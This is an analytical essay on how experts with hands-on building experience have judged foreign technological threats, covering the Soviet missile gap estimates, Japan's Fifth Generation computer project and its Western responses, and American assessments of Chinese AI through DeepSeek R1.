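In response to a hostile Senate hearing on the new estimate, Dulles set up a task force of about 30 analysts, headed by Edward Proctor, an economist who had led the CIA's work on the bombers. American contractors told the analysts what it had taken to deploy missiles in the United States, and the analysts used this to work out what signs a large Soviet deployment would produce. They concluded that deploying 500 missiles on the schedule in the estimates would require many factories and up to 500,000 construction workers.

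In early 1960 a working group from several agencies reviewed about 95 suspected Soviet launch sites, drawing on a list that the Air Force had at first kept to itself. The only site the group could confirm was the test range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan.

This is the episode's best evidence that hands-on experience is valuable, although Proctor's analysts had only second-hand knowledge, of the kind Collins and Evans call interactional expertise.

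Yet in August 1960 the CIA still expected the Soviets to have about 400 ICBMs by mid-1963, close to what the majority had forecast in February. One reason was that the Soviets kept testing their missile, which the Americans called the SS-6, and nobody saw why they would do that if they didn't mean to deploy it. Another was that the Americans had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union. The Hyland panel had pointed out that nobody had found production plants or bases for the Soviets' shorter-range missiles either, although the agencies believed that some of these missiles had been in service for years. If the Soviets had hidden those bases, they might be hiding ICBMs too.

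Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this suspicion. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and in June CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact in a paper on Soviet missile statements. He also bragged that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. When his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev answered that what mattered was "that Americans believed in our power", according to Greg Thielmann in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. An American engineer could have known how many workers mass production needed, but would have had to see into Soviet factories to know that it wasn't happening.

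### How much finding nothing should change an estimate

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, shows why people could look at the same empty photographs and disagree. Suppose that the Soviet programme is either large, with hundreds of launchers, or small, with a handful. Call the starting probability of a large programme *p*, and the chance that a large programme would escape notice *h*. Assume for simplicity that a small programme always escapes notice. After a search that finds nothing, the probability of a large programme is:

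*p* × *h* ÷ (*p* × *h* + 1 − *p*)

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from the estimates. Two analysts both start at even odds that a large programme exists, so *p* is 0.5. The first thinks it could stay hidden 20 percent of the time. After the search finds nothing, her figure is 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or 17 percent. The second thinks it could stay hidden 80 percent of the time, and ends at 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or 44 percent. The search lowers the first analyst's estimate much more than the second's.

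| Chance that a large programme stays hidden | Belief in a large programme, starting from 50% | Belief in a large programme, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 64% |
| 80% | 44% | 88% |

The right-hand column is closer to the position of an Air Force officer who was already confident that any hostile great power would build a big missile force. Even if he agrees that such a force is hard to hide, he still thinks after the search that it more likely than not exists.

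Hands-on experience can change *h*. Suppose cameras have covered a random fifth of the country and analysts would recognise any missile base in a photograph. If a large force needs only one base, the cameras will miss it 80 percent of the time. But if builders know that it needs seven, the chance of missing them all is 0.8⁷, or 21 percent, so finding no bases in the same photographs is much stronger evidence against a large force.

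This inference works only if the photographed fifth was a random sample, and it wasn't. The U-2's range and fear of Soviet protests limited where it flew. It had not photographed Plesetsk, in the far north, where the Soviets were building a base for the SS-6. Francis Gary Powers was supposed to photograph it on 1 May 1960, but the Soviets shot him down, and the flights stopped. Builders could judge how conspicuous a missile base was, but that knowledge was of little use until somebody photographed the right place.

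Some people treated *h* as 100 percent, which meant that failing to find missiles would not change their estimate. Kaplan describes officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and ICBMs, giving briefings to prove that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Their own service was installing the Atlas at the time, so they had ample opportunity to learn how much equipment an ICBM needed around it.

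### Three services that all built missiles

The Air Force was developing the Atlas and its successors, the Army had its own medium-range missile, the Jupiter, and the Navy was building Polaris. This experience did not lead the three services to similar judgements, and they moved further apart as the evidence accumulated. In the August 1960 estimate, the Air Force forecast 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, while the Army and the Navy forecast 200. The agencies added 36 dissenting footnotes to the estimate.

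Each service's forecast suited its budget. A large Soviet force would justify a large American one under the Air Force, while a small Soviet force would leave more money for the Army and Navy. Joan and John Bird, both former CIA analysts, conclude in their overview that the worst exaggerations came from the service most likely to benefit. This fits what Renshon called biased overestimation. Stoertz, who knew some of the officers, defended them. He thought a Strategic Air Command officer simply found it sensible for a large country to build a large striking force, and so expected the Soviets to build one.

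Self-interest helps explain why some forecasts were higher than others, but it is a weaker explanation for why they were all so high. In February 1960, even the Army and the Navy, which had strong reasons to estimate low, expected the Soviets to have about 140 ICBM launchers in mid-1961, when the actual number would be four. The CIA had no missile program to promote, and its forecast was also far too high. Everyone lacked the same facts, and almost everyone assumed that the Soviets wanted to threaten the United States with ICBMs as soon as they could.

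The Army and the Navy came closest in the end. In June 1961 they forecast "a few" launchers for that summer and 50 to 100 for mid-1962, not far above the actual 38. They had taken the lack of evidence for deployment more seriously than the others. But at least one senior sceptic may have been right for a bad reason. Keith Brewer, the head of naval intelligence, had worked at the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory during the war, and according to Kaplan he couldn't believe that any other country, least of all the Soviet Union, could do what he and his colleagues had done. For years he refused to accept that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb. Like Groves, he had concluded from building something difficult that foreigners couldn't do it. That belief, which had led to one of the worst forecasts of the Soviet bomb, now helped to produce one of the best forecasts of Soviet missiles.

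### What closed the gap

In August 1960 the United States recovered the first usable film from CORONA, its secret programme of reconnaissance satellites. That mission brought back more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together. The pictures were less sharp than the U-2's but covered far more ground. In December a satellite photographed an ICBM site for the first time. During 1961 analysts checked many suspected sites and found no missiles at most of them.

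Analysts also discovered that the launch sites in the field looked much like those at the Soviet test range. Stoertz called this a key to the whole matter, because it let them recognise a base in a photograph and, when they saw none, trust that none was there. They had learned what Soviet missile bases looked like from Soviet sites, and American missile builders couldn't have told them this.

A human source supported the evidence from the photographs. Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, first met his American and British handlers in April 1961. He told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet ICBM force was practically nonexistent, although he warned that the Soviets would eventually have many missiles. Proctor's deputy, Roland Inlow, had spent three years on the problem. When he read Penkovsky's first report, he thought that the earlier evidence on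 production and deployment "really hadn't been much".

The analysts could now see why the Soviets had tested the SS-6 so thoroughly and deployed so few. It was an excellent space rocket but a poor weapon. Its fuel had to stay extremely cold, so crews couldn't keep the missile fuelled for long, and each launcher needed a huge amount of equipment around it. The Soviets had decided to wait for the SS-7, a smaller missile that used storable fuel. American intelligence learned of the new missile after one exploded at Tyuratam in October 1960, killing or injuring hundreds of people.

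The Americans, who were building ICBMs themselves, came close to foreseeing this. In the 1958 estimate, the agencies noted that an ICBM with a 5,000-pound warhead would be large enough to cause serious logistical problems. But they took this as a reason to think that the Soviet warhead was lighter, probably about 2,000 pounds. It didn't occur to them that the Soviets might build the awkward missile and then deploy hardly any. The Atlas also burned liquid oxygen, which crews couldn't keep in the missile for long, and the United States was planning to deploy it in large numbers anyway. An estimator who knew the American programme well therefore had an example of a government fielding an inconvenient first missile.

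In September 1961 Dulles recalled the Hyland panel. Only Hyland and William Perry had served in 1959, but the new members had similar backgrounds and included the technical director of Polaris and the deputy commander of the Air Force's missile and space systems. This time the panel had satellite photographs. It concluded that the Soviets had no more than 25 working launch pads, and an NIE on 21 September put the number between 10 and 25. The 1959 panel, equally experienced but without photographs, had expected 100 missiles by about the end of 1960. This is the episode's closest approximation to a controlled comparison between experience and evidence, and nearly all the difference between the panels' estimates came from the evidence.

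The Air Force still dissented, predicting the Soviets would deploy the SS-6 as a stopgap. Stoertz thought there may have been holdouts as late as the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

### When the Americans had missiles of their own

If American estimators went wrong in the 1950s partly because nobody had deployed an ICBM, they should have done better in the 1960s. By then the United States had hundreds of missiles in service, and its satellites were photographing the Soviet Union regularly.

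The strategist Albert Wohlstetter, in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), tested the common belief that the United States always overestimated Soviet forces. He went through the Secretary of Defense's annual statements to Congress on the military budget, from 1962 onwards, and collected every long-term forecast of Soviet strategic weapons that he could check by mid-1972. He left out short-term forecasts that mostly concerned launchers already under construction. He then compared the remaining 51 forecasts, nearly all of which gave a high and a low figure, with the number of weapons the Soviets turned out to have.

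| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | Middle of the range was too high | Average middle figure as a share of the actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 0 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 77% |

The middle of the forecast range exceeded the actual number in only 2 of the 51 cases, and even the top reached it in only 9. Wohlstetter also found no sign that forecasters learned from their errors as information accumulated.

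He used the Secretary's statements instead of NIEs because they contained precise predictions and bore directly on what the United States bought. The Secretary had also said that the top of his range was above the highest figure in the NIEs. If that was true, the agencies' forecasts were usually too low as well.

Wohlstetter explained the underestimates partly as a reaction to the missile gap, since public embarrassment over an error in one direction encourages errors in the other. He also blamed the view, common among American experts, that a country needed only enough missiles, perhaps 200, to destroy some of its enemy's cities. They attributed this view to the Soviets, and whenever Soviet construction paused, commentators announced that it was levelling off. Bad weather or preparations to deploy a newer missile may have caused some of the pauses.

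According to Wohlstetter, American missile-gap forecasts for 1963 overestimated the number of Soviet ICBMs and underestimated the number of medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not the United States. The two errors roughly cancelled out. The Americans had expected the Soviets to give priority to attacking the United States.

Wohlstetter's count is weaker evidence than 51 forecasts would normally be. Most of them concerned the same large Soviet build-up, so anyone who failed to foresee it would have been wrong repeatedly. The Secretary's statements were also arguments for a policy, the kind of source that Bollfrass excluded from his study of nuclear estimates. A Secretary who wanted to limit American forces had a reason to prefer low forecasts. Wohlstetter also had a stake in the argument. In 1959, as an analyst at RAND, he published a famous warning that a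 Soviet surprise attack might destroy the American bomber force. Kaplan argues that this work depended on the inflated estimates. After the 1958 estimate, the CIA stopped sending NIEs to contractors, so RAND's analysts saw mainly the Air Force's figures. When they tested their conclusions against 150 or 250 Soviet missiles, they thought they were being cautious.

Thielmann draws the opposite lesson from the later Cold War. He says the United States often tried to close gaps it thought the Soviets were opening, and discovered much later that Moscow had been struggling to catch up. He and Wohlstetter could both be right, because he mostly describes public alarms, while Wohlstetter counted numerical forecasts up to 1972. Stoertz remembered both overestimates and substantial underestimates in the years after the missile gap.

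Politics can't easily explain one part of Wohlstetter's data. American forecasts of launchers that the Soviets had already started building were on average 3 percent too low for ICBMs and 2 percent too high for submarine-launched missiles. Forecasts of launchers not yet started allowed for only about a third of the ICBMs and half of the submarine-launched missiles that followed. The same people made both kinds of forecast with the same experience, but satellites could photograph only the launchers under construction, not those that Soviet leaders had yet to order.

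## Japan's Fifth Generation project: whether builders are less alarmed

In October 1981, at a conference in Tokyo, Japan announced a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason. The loudest warning in the United States came from Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had spent years making the kind of program Japan wanted these computers to run, and who had advised the Japanese planners. His alarm counts against the idea that building a technology makes people less afraid of a rival's version of it.

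### What Japan set out to build

The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which guided Japan's industrial policy, sponsored the project. In April 1982 it opened the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo, with researchers on loan from eight electronics companies and two national laboratories. Engineers counted four earlier generations of computer, based on vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very dense chips. *The Japanese Create a Stir* (Nilsson, 2013) describes the goal of the fifth generation as computers that could draw inferences from large stores of knowledge and communicate with people in natural language.

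ICOT planned to do this by running logic programs on parallel computers. Instead of listing the steps the machine must carry out, as in an ordinary program, a logic programmer writes down facts and rules, and the machine searches for a combination of them that answers a question. Given the facts that Akiko is Ken's mother and Ken is Yumi's father, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, it can work out that Akiko is Yumi's grandparent. Each use of a rule is an inference. Most computers of the time carried out one step after another, but a parallel computer has many processors and could try many rules at once, so the planners expected it to run large logic programs quickly.

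The obvious use for such a machine was the expert system, a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as rules and applies them to new cases. Feigenbaum, who specialized in expert systems, published a book about the Japanese project in 1983 with Pamela McCorduck, a science writer.

A magazine article adapted from Feigenbaum and McCorduck's *The fifth generation* (1984) reported that the government planned to spend about $450 million over the decade and expected companies to match or even double that. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the project eventually received ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million, and employed about 100 young engineers. The two dollar figures are close only because the yen had risen. A dollar bought about 220 yen in 1981, so the announced sum was roughly ¥100 billion, while Ishikawa's conversion uses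 130 yen to the dollar. In yen, the project received a little over half of the planned government money, and the shortfall is larger if the expected company contributions are counted.

### What Feigenbaum had learned from building

Feigenbaum's group at Stanford had produced DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, and MYCIN, which diagnosed infections and recommended treatment. He concluded that a program's knowledge of its subject mattered more than its general ability to reason. By the early 1980s companies were paying for expert systems, and Feigenbaum had helped found two firms that sold them.

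Feigenbaum and McCorduck compared AI with the car in 1890. A few hand-built machines worked but were awkward to use, and Japan had decided to mass-produce them. The rest of their case was mostly economic. They thought wealth would come to depend on knowledge more than on land, labour or capital. Japan, with few natural resources and an educated population, had every reason to pursue machines that would multiply what knowledge workers could do. The first country to get them would make better products in every industry and so hold a lasting advantage. They concluded that the United States needed a large national programme too, or it might become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society".

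They also wrote that success, "even partial", would put Japan far ahead in the world's information business. A critic could therefore show that Japan would miss most of its technical targets without refuting their warning. But whether partial success would give Japan that lead depended on markets, and Feigenbaum had learned little about markets from his work on DENDRAL and MYCIN.

Feigenbaum's experience also included a warning that he gave too little weight. MYCIN's 475 rules had taken twenty person-years to produce, according to *ARPA and SCI*, an online review of a history of American AI funding. American planners soon wanted expert systems with 30,000 rules, which would take more than 1,200 person-years at MYCIN's pace. In the 1970s, Feigenbaum had himself called the acquisition of knowledge a critical bottleneck. ICOT's parallel machines would apply rules faster, but they would not speed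 up the work of extracting rules from experts.

Unlike the Americans who estimated Soviet missiles, Feigenbaum could go and look at the Japanese project. He and McCorduck visited ICOT in August 1982 and found forty researchers working at long tables in one room. They had a couple of Apple II personal computers, two or three minicomputers and four terminals connected to a larger machine elsewhere. Some researchers thought the project much too ambitious, and their companies had lent them only under pressure from MITI. The hardware team presented a two-year plan for a prototype, which its members already considered reckless. ICOT's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, told them to try for eighteen months and to relax their quality checks.

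The visit did little to calm Feigenbaum and McCorduck, though another visitor might have concluded that the project was small and rushed. They admired Fuchi's daring and wrote that if the project could be done, he would do it, and they already believed that it could.

### What other technical people thought

Other builders besides Feigenbaum were worried. Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, feared that the Japanese would take American advances and get them to market first. *Computers that think in Japanese?*, a 1984 newspaper article, reports that Gordon Bell, the architect of a very successful minicomputer, was alarmed too, though its source was Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book.

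Ehud Shapiro, an Israeli computer scientist, knew more than any of them about the project's central idea because he designed logic programming languages. His trip report, *The fifth generation project* (1983), presented the project as part of Japan's effort to become a leader in the computer industry and as an answer to the accusation that Japan exploited foreign knowledge without contributing any. ICOT therefore planned to do original research and share the results with researchers abroad. Shapiro was enthusiastic about the technology, and he worked with the Japanese instead of raising an alarm.

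The sharpest sceptic was Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had written ELIZA, an early program that imitated conversation. Reviewing the book for The New York Review of Books in October 1983, he predicted that the Japanese would build some remarkable hardware but "nothing radically in advance of American designs". He recalled that in 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had declared that some machines could already think, learn and create, and would soon handle the whole range of problems that people could. Twenty-five years later, Japan was announcing much the same goal. Weizenbaum based his forecast on AI's record, which anyone could have looked up.

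Much of the review was about morality. Weizenbaum objected to military uses of AI and to the book's idea of a robot companion for old people. In their reply that December, Feigenbaum and McCorduck said the robot was an obvious joke, and they did not defend their forecast. Weizenbaum answered that he and Feigenbaum had been friends for more than twenty years and that he had praised Feigenbaum's work in AI. So he was not dismissing expert systems out of ignorance, but his dislike of where AI was heading may have made him more inclined to expect failure.

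J. Marshall Unger, a linguist who specialised in Japanese, had no hands-on experience of AI, but he knew more about the Japanese writing system than most of the computer scientists did. His book *The Fifth Generation Fallacy* (1987) traced the project to the difficulty of using that system on computers. Japanese uses thousands of characters, which makes typing, sorting and storing text much harder than in an alphabetic language. Unger argued that Japan was counting on AI to overcome a problem that it could solve more cheaply by using the alphabet on computers. His explanation doesn't cover the whole project, since ICOT's logic programs had many uses unrelated to writing, but it offers a domestic motive that had nothing to do with defeating the United States.

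| Judge | Relevant experience | View of the project |
|---|---|---|
| Feigenbaum | Built expert systems | Even partial success would give Japan a commanding lead |
| Dertouzos | Directed a large computer science laboratory | Japan might get American ideas to market first |
| Bell | Designed minicomputers | Alarmed, according to Feigenbaum and McCorduck |
| Shapiro | Designed logic programming languages | Promising research, which Japan planned to share |
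| Weizenbaum | Wrote an early conversation program | Good hardware, but no great advance on American designs |
| Unger | Studied the Japanese language | A costly way round a problem with writing |

The builders in this table disagree as much as the builders who forecast the first Soviet bomb. Feigenbaum and Shapiro both expected the technology to work. Feigenbaum was alarmed because he saw an American lead at risk, while Shapiro, who had tied his research to ICOT's success, was pleased. Weizenbaum was calm about Japan because he doubted that anybody could build what the Japanese had promised.

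### A threat that helped to raise money

Japan's announcement prompted several programmes in other countries. Early in 1982 William Norris, chairman of the computer company Control Data, called eighteen industry leaders to a meeting in Florida, partly in response to Dertouzos's warnings. They founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research company owned by its members. Bobby Inman, a retired admiral who had directed the National Security Agency and been deputy director of the CIA, headed it. The members jointly researched chip packaging, software, computer architecture and computer-aided design, and those that funded a project had exclusive use of its patents for three years. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) reports that nineteen companies had joined when MCC opened in September 1983, and that members invested $300 million in it over the next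 eight years.

Britain sent a group of officials, academics and businesspeople to the Tokyo conference to explore working with Japan. It then set up its own Alvey programme, which ran from 1984 to 1990, and the European Community started the European Strategic Programme on Research in Information Technology (ESPRIT). *Project START*, an article in Communications of the ACM, describes MCC, Alvey and ESPRIT as responses to "Japan's challenge". Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, puts Alvey at $500 million and ESPRIT at $1.5 billion over five years, and thinks ESPRIT's size was also a reaction to the next American programme, Strategic Computing.

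DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, spent an extra $1 billion on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993. Spending on Strategic Computing, MCC, Alvey and ESPRIT totalled about $3.3 billion, nearly eight times what Japan's project received. The comparison is rough, because the Western programmes covered much more than logic programming, but it gives an idea of how much larger the response was than the project that prompted it.

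Roland and Shiman had access to many of DARPA's records and interviewed the people who ran Strategic Computing. In their account, the desire for more money came before the fear of Japan. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, thought budget cuts in the 1970s had left the field short of money, and that advances in chips, parallel computers and AI were ready to exploit. He took his proposal to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, in the autumn of 1981, just as Japan was announcing its plans.

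Cooper decided Japan's project was no major threat. He thought it was mainly for machine translation, which Japan needed more than Western countries did, and its technical approach didn't impress him. He had some experience with parallel computers, having taken a week to approve building one in 1977 as head of a NASA space centre. That machine arrived six years later. But the Japanese project gave him what Roland and Shiman call "a potent political lever for attracting new money".

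In his written proposal of September 1982, Kahn cited competition with Japan as the reason to spend roughly $650 million to $730 million over six years. He argued that Japan had overtaken the United States in memory chips within a decade and that AI was "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". By May 1983 the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the rival in the proposal, though the technical plan had changed much less. Congressional staff had advised Cooper that such a large request needed a hard-hitting case, and Cooper wanted the case to include military applications.

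Some of the fear was sincere. Cooper's superior, Richard DeLauer, who ran research at the Pentagon, was worried about Japan. So was Dertouzos, whose alarm helped create MCC. Without the Japanese announcement, Kahn would probably still have asked for more money, but he might have received less or waited longer. Japan was more clearly a cause of MCC and Alvey than of Strategic Computing.

Feigenbaum's alarm was useful to Cooper, even though Cooper didn't share it. Congress had little reason to trust a DARPA official who warned about Japan while asking for money, but it could not easily dismiss the leading maker of expert systems. Feigenbaum also had a financial interest, since Strategic Computing gave contracts for general-purpose expert-system software to Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, the two companies he had helped to found.

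### How the project ended

ICOT finished its main work in 1992 and spent one more year on evaluation and improvements. Its engineers had built several parallel computers, a programming language for them, and an operating system called PIMOS, written from scratch in a logic programming language. The machines ran at roughly the speed the planners had wanted, about 150 million logical inferences per second.

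Specialists in logic programming were impressed. Bibel's *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992) praised ICOT for showing that engineers could use logic as a single framework for designing machines and software together, and for the enormous gains ICOT got from parallelism. Philip Treleaven, a British adviser to governments on industrial research, thought the plan was the most valuable part. His *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* described how the Japanese had gathered their own experts, collected information from the best people abroad, agreed on a picture of the future and passed it on to industry.

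Shapiro was more critical when he returned in June 1992 for an evaluation workshop. In *Report*, Shapiro (1992) judged that ICOT had met its technological goals and raised Japan's standing. But he and others who believed in the approach had hoped that by then logic programming would be beyond doubt the better method and commercial uses would be well under way, and neither had happened. ICOT's engineers had developed applications to show off the technology, and Shapiro thought that people who needed the applications should have built them. Most speakers at the workshop thought the special hardware less important than the software, and some called the investment in the hardware a mistake. The software ran only on ICOT's own machines, so few people elsewhere could use it.

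The workshop was not neutral. Shapiro joked that a "Logic Programming Mafia" was waging psychological warfare on the two MITI officials in the audience to persuade them to keep ICOT open. If specialists with that motive still conceded that the project had not proved its approach superior, their concession deserves some weight.

The project's leaders described it as research. In *Preface*, their introduction to the final evaluation, Uchida and Fuchi wrote that they had aimed to build a prototype to evaluate the new technologies objectively, and that many of the technical problems had been difficult. In 1993 Feigenbaum credited ICOT with reaching its planned speed, but he found that its applications were only demonstrations that nobody had put to work. He also chaired a panel on expert systems in Japan, and Stanford University News Service reported that in 1994 he told scientists in San Francisco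 that Japanese companies "just do it without endless analysis and discussion". He had been right that Japanese firms would readily adopt expert systems, but this had not given Japan the lead he had predicted.

Strategic Computing ran into the same obstacle as ICOT. According to Roland and Shiman, it never produced the machine intelligence its planners had promised. Faster computers arrived as planned, but according to *ARPA and SCI*, expert systems failed to grow with them. Engineers couldn't encode enough knowledge, and the rules were hard to connect to images and sound. Within about four years, DARPA's managers were preparing to end the contracts with Teknowledge and IntelliCorp. The programme did better with parallel computing, and one of its planning systems helped the military organise transport and supplies for the 1991 Gulf War.

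Garvey complains that American computer scientists called Japan's project a failure without judging the Western programmes by the same standard. He has a point, since both sides missed their AI goals but produced useful computer science.

### Where the alarm went wrong

The technical forecast, the part that experience should have improved, was wrong. Feigenbaum had good reason to believe in expert systems in narrow fields, where he had seen them work. But he also expected them to spread across the economy by the mid-1990s, and they didn't. His long practice made him confident that the method would extend much further, even though nobody had tried it on the scale he had in mind.

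The missile engineers MacKenzie studied had tests that gave them reason to doubt, but Feigenbaum and Fuchi had no finished fifth-generation computer to test. They had built an earlier technology and were forecasting a later one, which put them closer to the committed users in MacKenzie's certainty trough. In a young field, experience building one technology may therefore be poor preparation for judging the next.

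Garvey argues that Feigenbaum misjudged Japan's intentions even more badly, since the plan included no commercial products and did not aim to dominate the world economy. There is good evidence for this. Fuchi told Creative Computing in 1984 that companies could pursue short-term benefits without a national project, and that ICOT's purpose was to develop basic technology. ICOT also published its work and invited foreign researchers in.

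But Garvey makes the project sound more innocent than it was. Feigenbaum and McCorduck quoted Japanese planners who expected the research to strengthen Japan's computer industry and give the country "bargaining power". MITI had already helped Japanese firms succeed in other industries, and eight electronics companies were lending their engineers to ICOT. Feigenbaum and McCorduck were right that Japan hoped to gain commercially, but they mistook a long-term research programme for a plan to capture a market.

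Garvey also thinks Feigenbaum exaggerated the threat deliberately. In his keynote speech at the 1981 conference, Feigenbaum praised the Japanese plan and called for more international collaboration. Soon after he got home, he began touring American computer science departments at his own expense to warn about it. Garvey argues that AI had lost its credibility with funders in the 1970s and that Feigenbaum used fear of Japan to win it back.

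Feigenbaum's striking change of tone doesn't prove that he was insincere, though he plainly stood to gain from more money for expert systems. A person who thinks a technology will transform the economy can welcome a foreign project in Tokyo and then urge his own country to start one, and someone who pays for his own warning tour probably believes at least some of what he says. Feigenbaum had started companies because he believed in expert systems, and the same belief made the Japanese project look dangerous to him. Both his financial interest and his beliefs gave him reason to warn about it, so the record can't show how much each contributed.

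Japan's own builders made much the same mistake about the technology. Fuchi gave up a secure government post to run ICOT, and his team spent years on special machines whose value even friendly evaluators came to doubt. Feigenbaum could not have corrected his forecast by asking them, since they were as hopeful as he was. The doubters were at the Japanese computer companies, which also had plenty of hands-on experience, but in making computers that customers would buy. Some of these companies had expected from the start that the project would be an international embarrassment.

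## Chinese AI: how builders and outsiders have judged it

Chinese AI is much easier to check than Japan's Fifth Generation machines, which nobody could test until engineers had spent years building them. Many Chinese companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and try within days. But Americans were making confident judgements about Chinese AI years before there was much to download, and outsiders still can't test China's military systems.

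### Judgements before 2025

In 2017 China's government announced a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, claimed in talks with US intelligence officials that an "AGI Manhattan Project" was already under way in China, and asked for billions in government money so that OpenAI could keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the mental work people can. Transformer's article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that one official later concluded the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

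Nine years later there is still no public sign of such a project. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most detailed plan for AI, doesn't mention AGI, and that the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project on that scale would require. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI and are not aiming for AGI. Altman was running a laboratory, but his claim was about a choice by the Chinese government, and his work gave him no special knowledge of that.

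In 2021 Nicolas Chaillan, the former Pentagon software chief, called the contest with China "a done deal." He later wrote on LinkedIn that he had never claimed the United States had lost. He said he meant that it would have no chance in 15 years unless it woke up, and that China was already leading in AI and cyber operations. Nobody can test the first claim until about 2036, but the second was wrong. Chaillan had resigned, frustrated by the Pentagon's slow adoption of AI, and he also complained that Google was reluctant to work with it. He had seen the American obstacles firsthand and seems to have assumed that China had none.

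His critics didn't do much better. The Next Web called the idea that the United States was losing "laughable", and pointed out that Google was worth 18 times as much as Baidu, one of China's biggest AI companies. It was right that the United States led in 2021. But DeepSeek, the Chinese company that alarmed Washington in 2025, didn't exist in 2021, so comparing the value of established firms couldn't have predicted its rise.

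The best-known sceptic was Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing about AI. By 2019 he was already arguing that China's abilities were exaggerated, and Vanian (2019), in *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, contrasted his view with the conventional wisdom that China was close to leading the world. In June 2023 he, Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao made a fuller case in *Foreign Affairs*. All three were researchers and analysts who did not train models, though Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time.

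*The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023) drew on conversations with Chinese researchers and a close look at Chinese products. The researchers thought that China's large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. In 2021, Forbes had been thrilled by a Chinese system called WuDao 2.0, which had ten times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as OpenAI's GPT-3. But WuDao combined several models, which made the count misleading. Baidu showed only recorded examples when it launched its Ernie Bot. Of the Chinese models with identifiable chips, 17 used Nvidia's and three used Chinese ones. Censorship also held the models back. One Chinese chief executive joked that they weren't even allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine suggested 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square killings.

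They concluded that China trailed by "years, not months" and compared American fears to the bomber gap and the missile gap. Ding gave a shorter estimate in an interview the same year, *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, putting the Chinese lag behind GPT-3 at one and a half to two years.

Toner, Xiao and Ding were right that China would not surge ahead, and right about WuDao and Ernie Bot, but their estimate of the lag didn't last. If Chinese laboratories had stayed two or three years behind, their best models in January 2025 would have resembled American models from 2022 or very early 2023, before GPT-4. They were much better than that. Either the gap was smaller than the Chinese researchers believed, or it closed very quickly. Toner, Xiao and Ding allowed that Chinese AI might "turn a corner", but readers who concluded that the lag was "years, not months" were badly prepared for 2025.

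In testimony in December 2023, Jack Shanahan cited his own experience to dismiss the idea that the United States had lost the AI race, without mentioning the missile gap. He had sounded more worried a few years earlier, soon after Google stopped working with the Pentagon on AI, when Business Insider quoted him on the strength China drew from close ties between its companies and its army. A man who worked on AI in China had laughed when Shanahan asked him whether a Chinese company could refuse as Google had.

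Shanahan may have grown calmer as he learned how hard it is to field AI, which would fit the claim that building reduces fear. But he had also retired by 2023 and no longer had a programme to fund, and he did not explain the change.

### DeepSeek R1

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in many written steps before answering. OpenAI had introduced the first prominent model of this type, o1, four months earlier. R1 roughly matched o1 in DeepSeek's published tests of mathematics and programming, and anyone could download R1 for free.

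Much of the alarm was about money. DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3, and estimated in its paper on V3 that the final training run cost $5.6 million. It calculated this by multiplying 2.8 million hours of chip use by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that the figure left out earlier research and experiments, but many people took it as the whole cost of competing with American companies that were spending billions. On 27 January, investors feared that AI would need far fewer chips than they had thought, and shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 17 percent, cutting nearly $600 billion from its value.

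Politicians took R1 as support for views they already held. Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. Transformer quotes David Sacks, his AI adviser, as saying that R1 showed Trump had been right to cancel President Biden's order on AI safety. Trump had cancelled it on the day R1 came out, so R1 could not have been the reason.

Within days Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay titled *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He disputed the claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. He said he could speak only for Anthropic, but its Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He thought V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. By his estimate, the cost of reaching a given level of ability had been falling about fourfold a year, so he would have expected a cheaper model by then.

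At that rate, matching a nine-month-old model should cost a little over a third as much as the original, since 4 to the power of 0.75 is 2.8. If the original had cost $30 million (an illustrative figure), the new one would cost about $11 million. DeepSeek's figure was lower still, but Amodei thought V3 was weaker than Anthropic's model, so he treated it as good engineering that was roughly on trend. He also repeated reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 advanced chips, worth around $1 billion, which would make the company's total spending much closer to that of an American laboratory.

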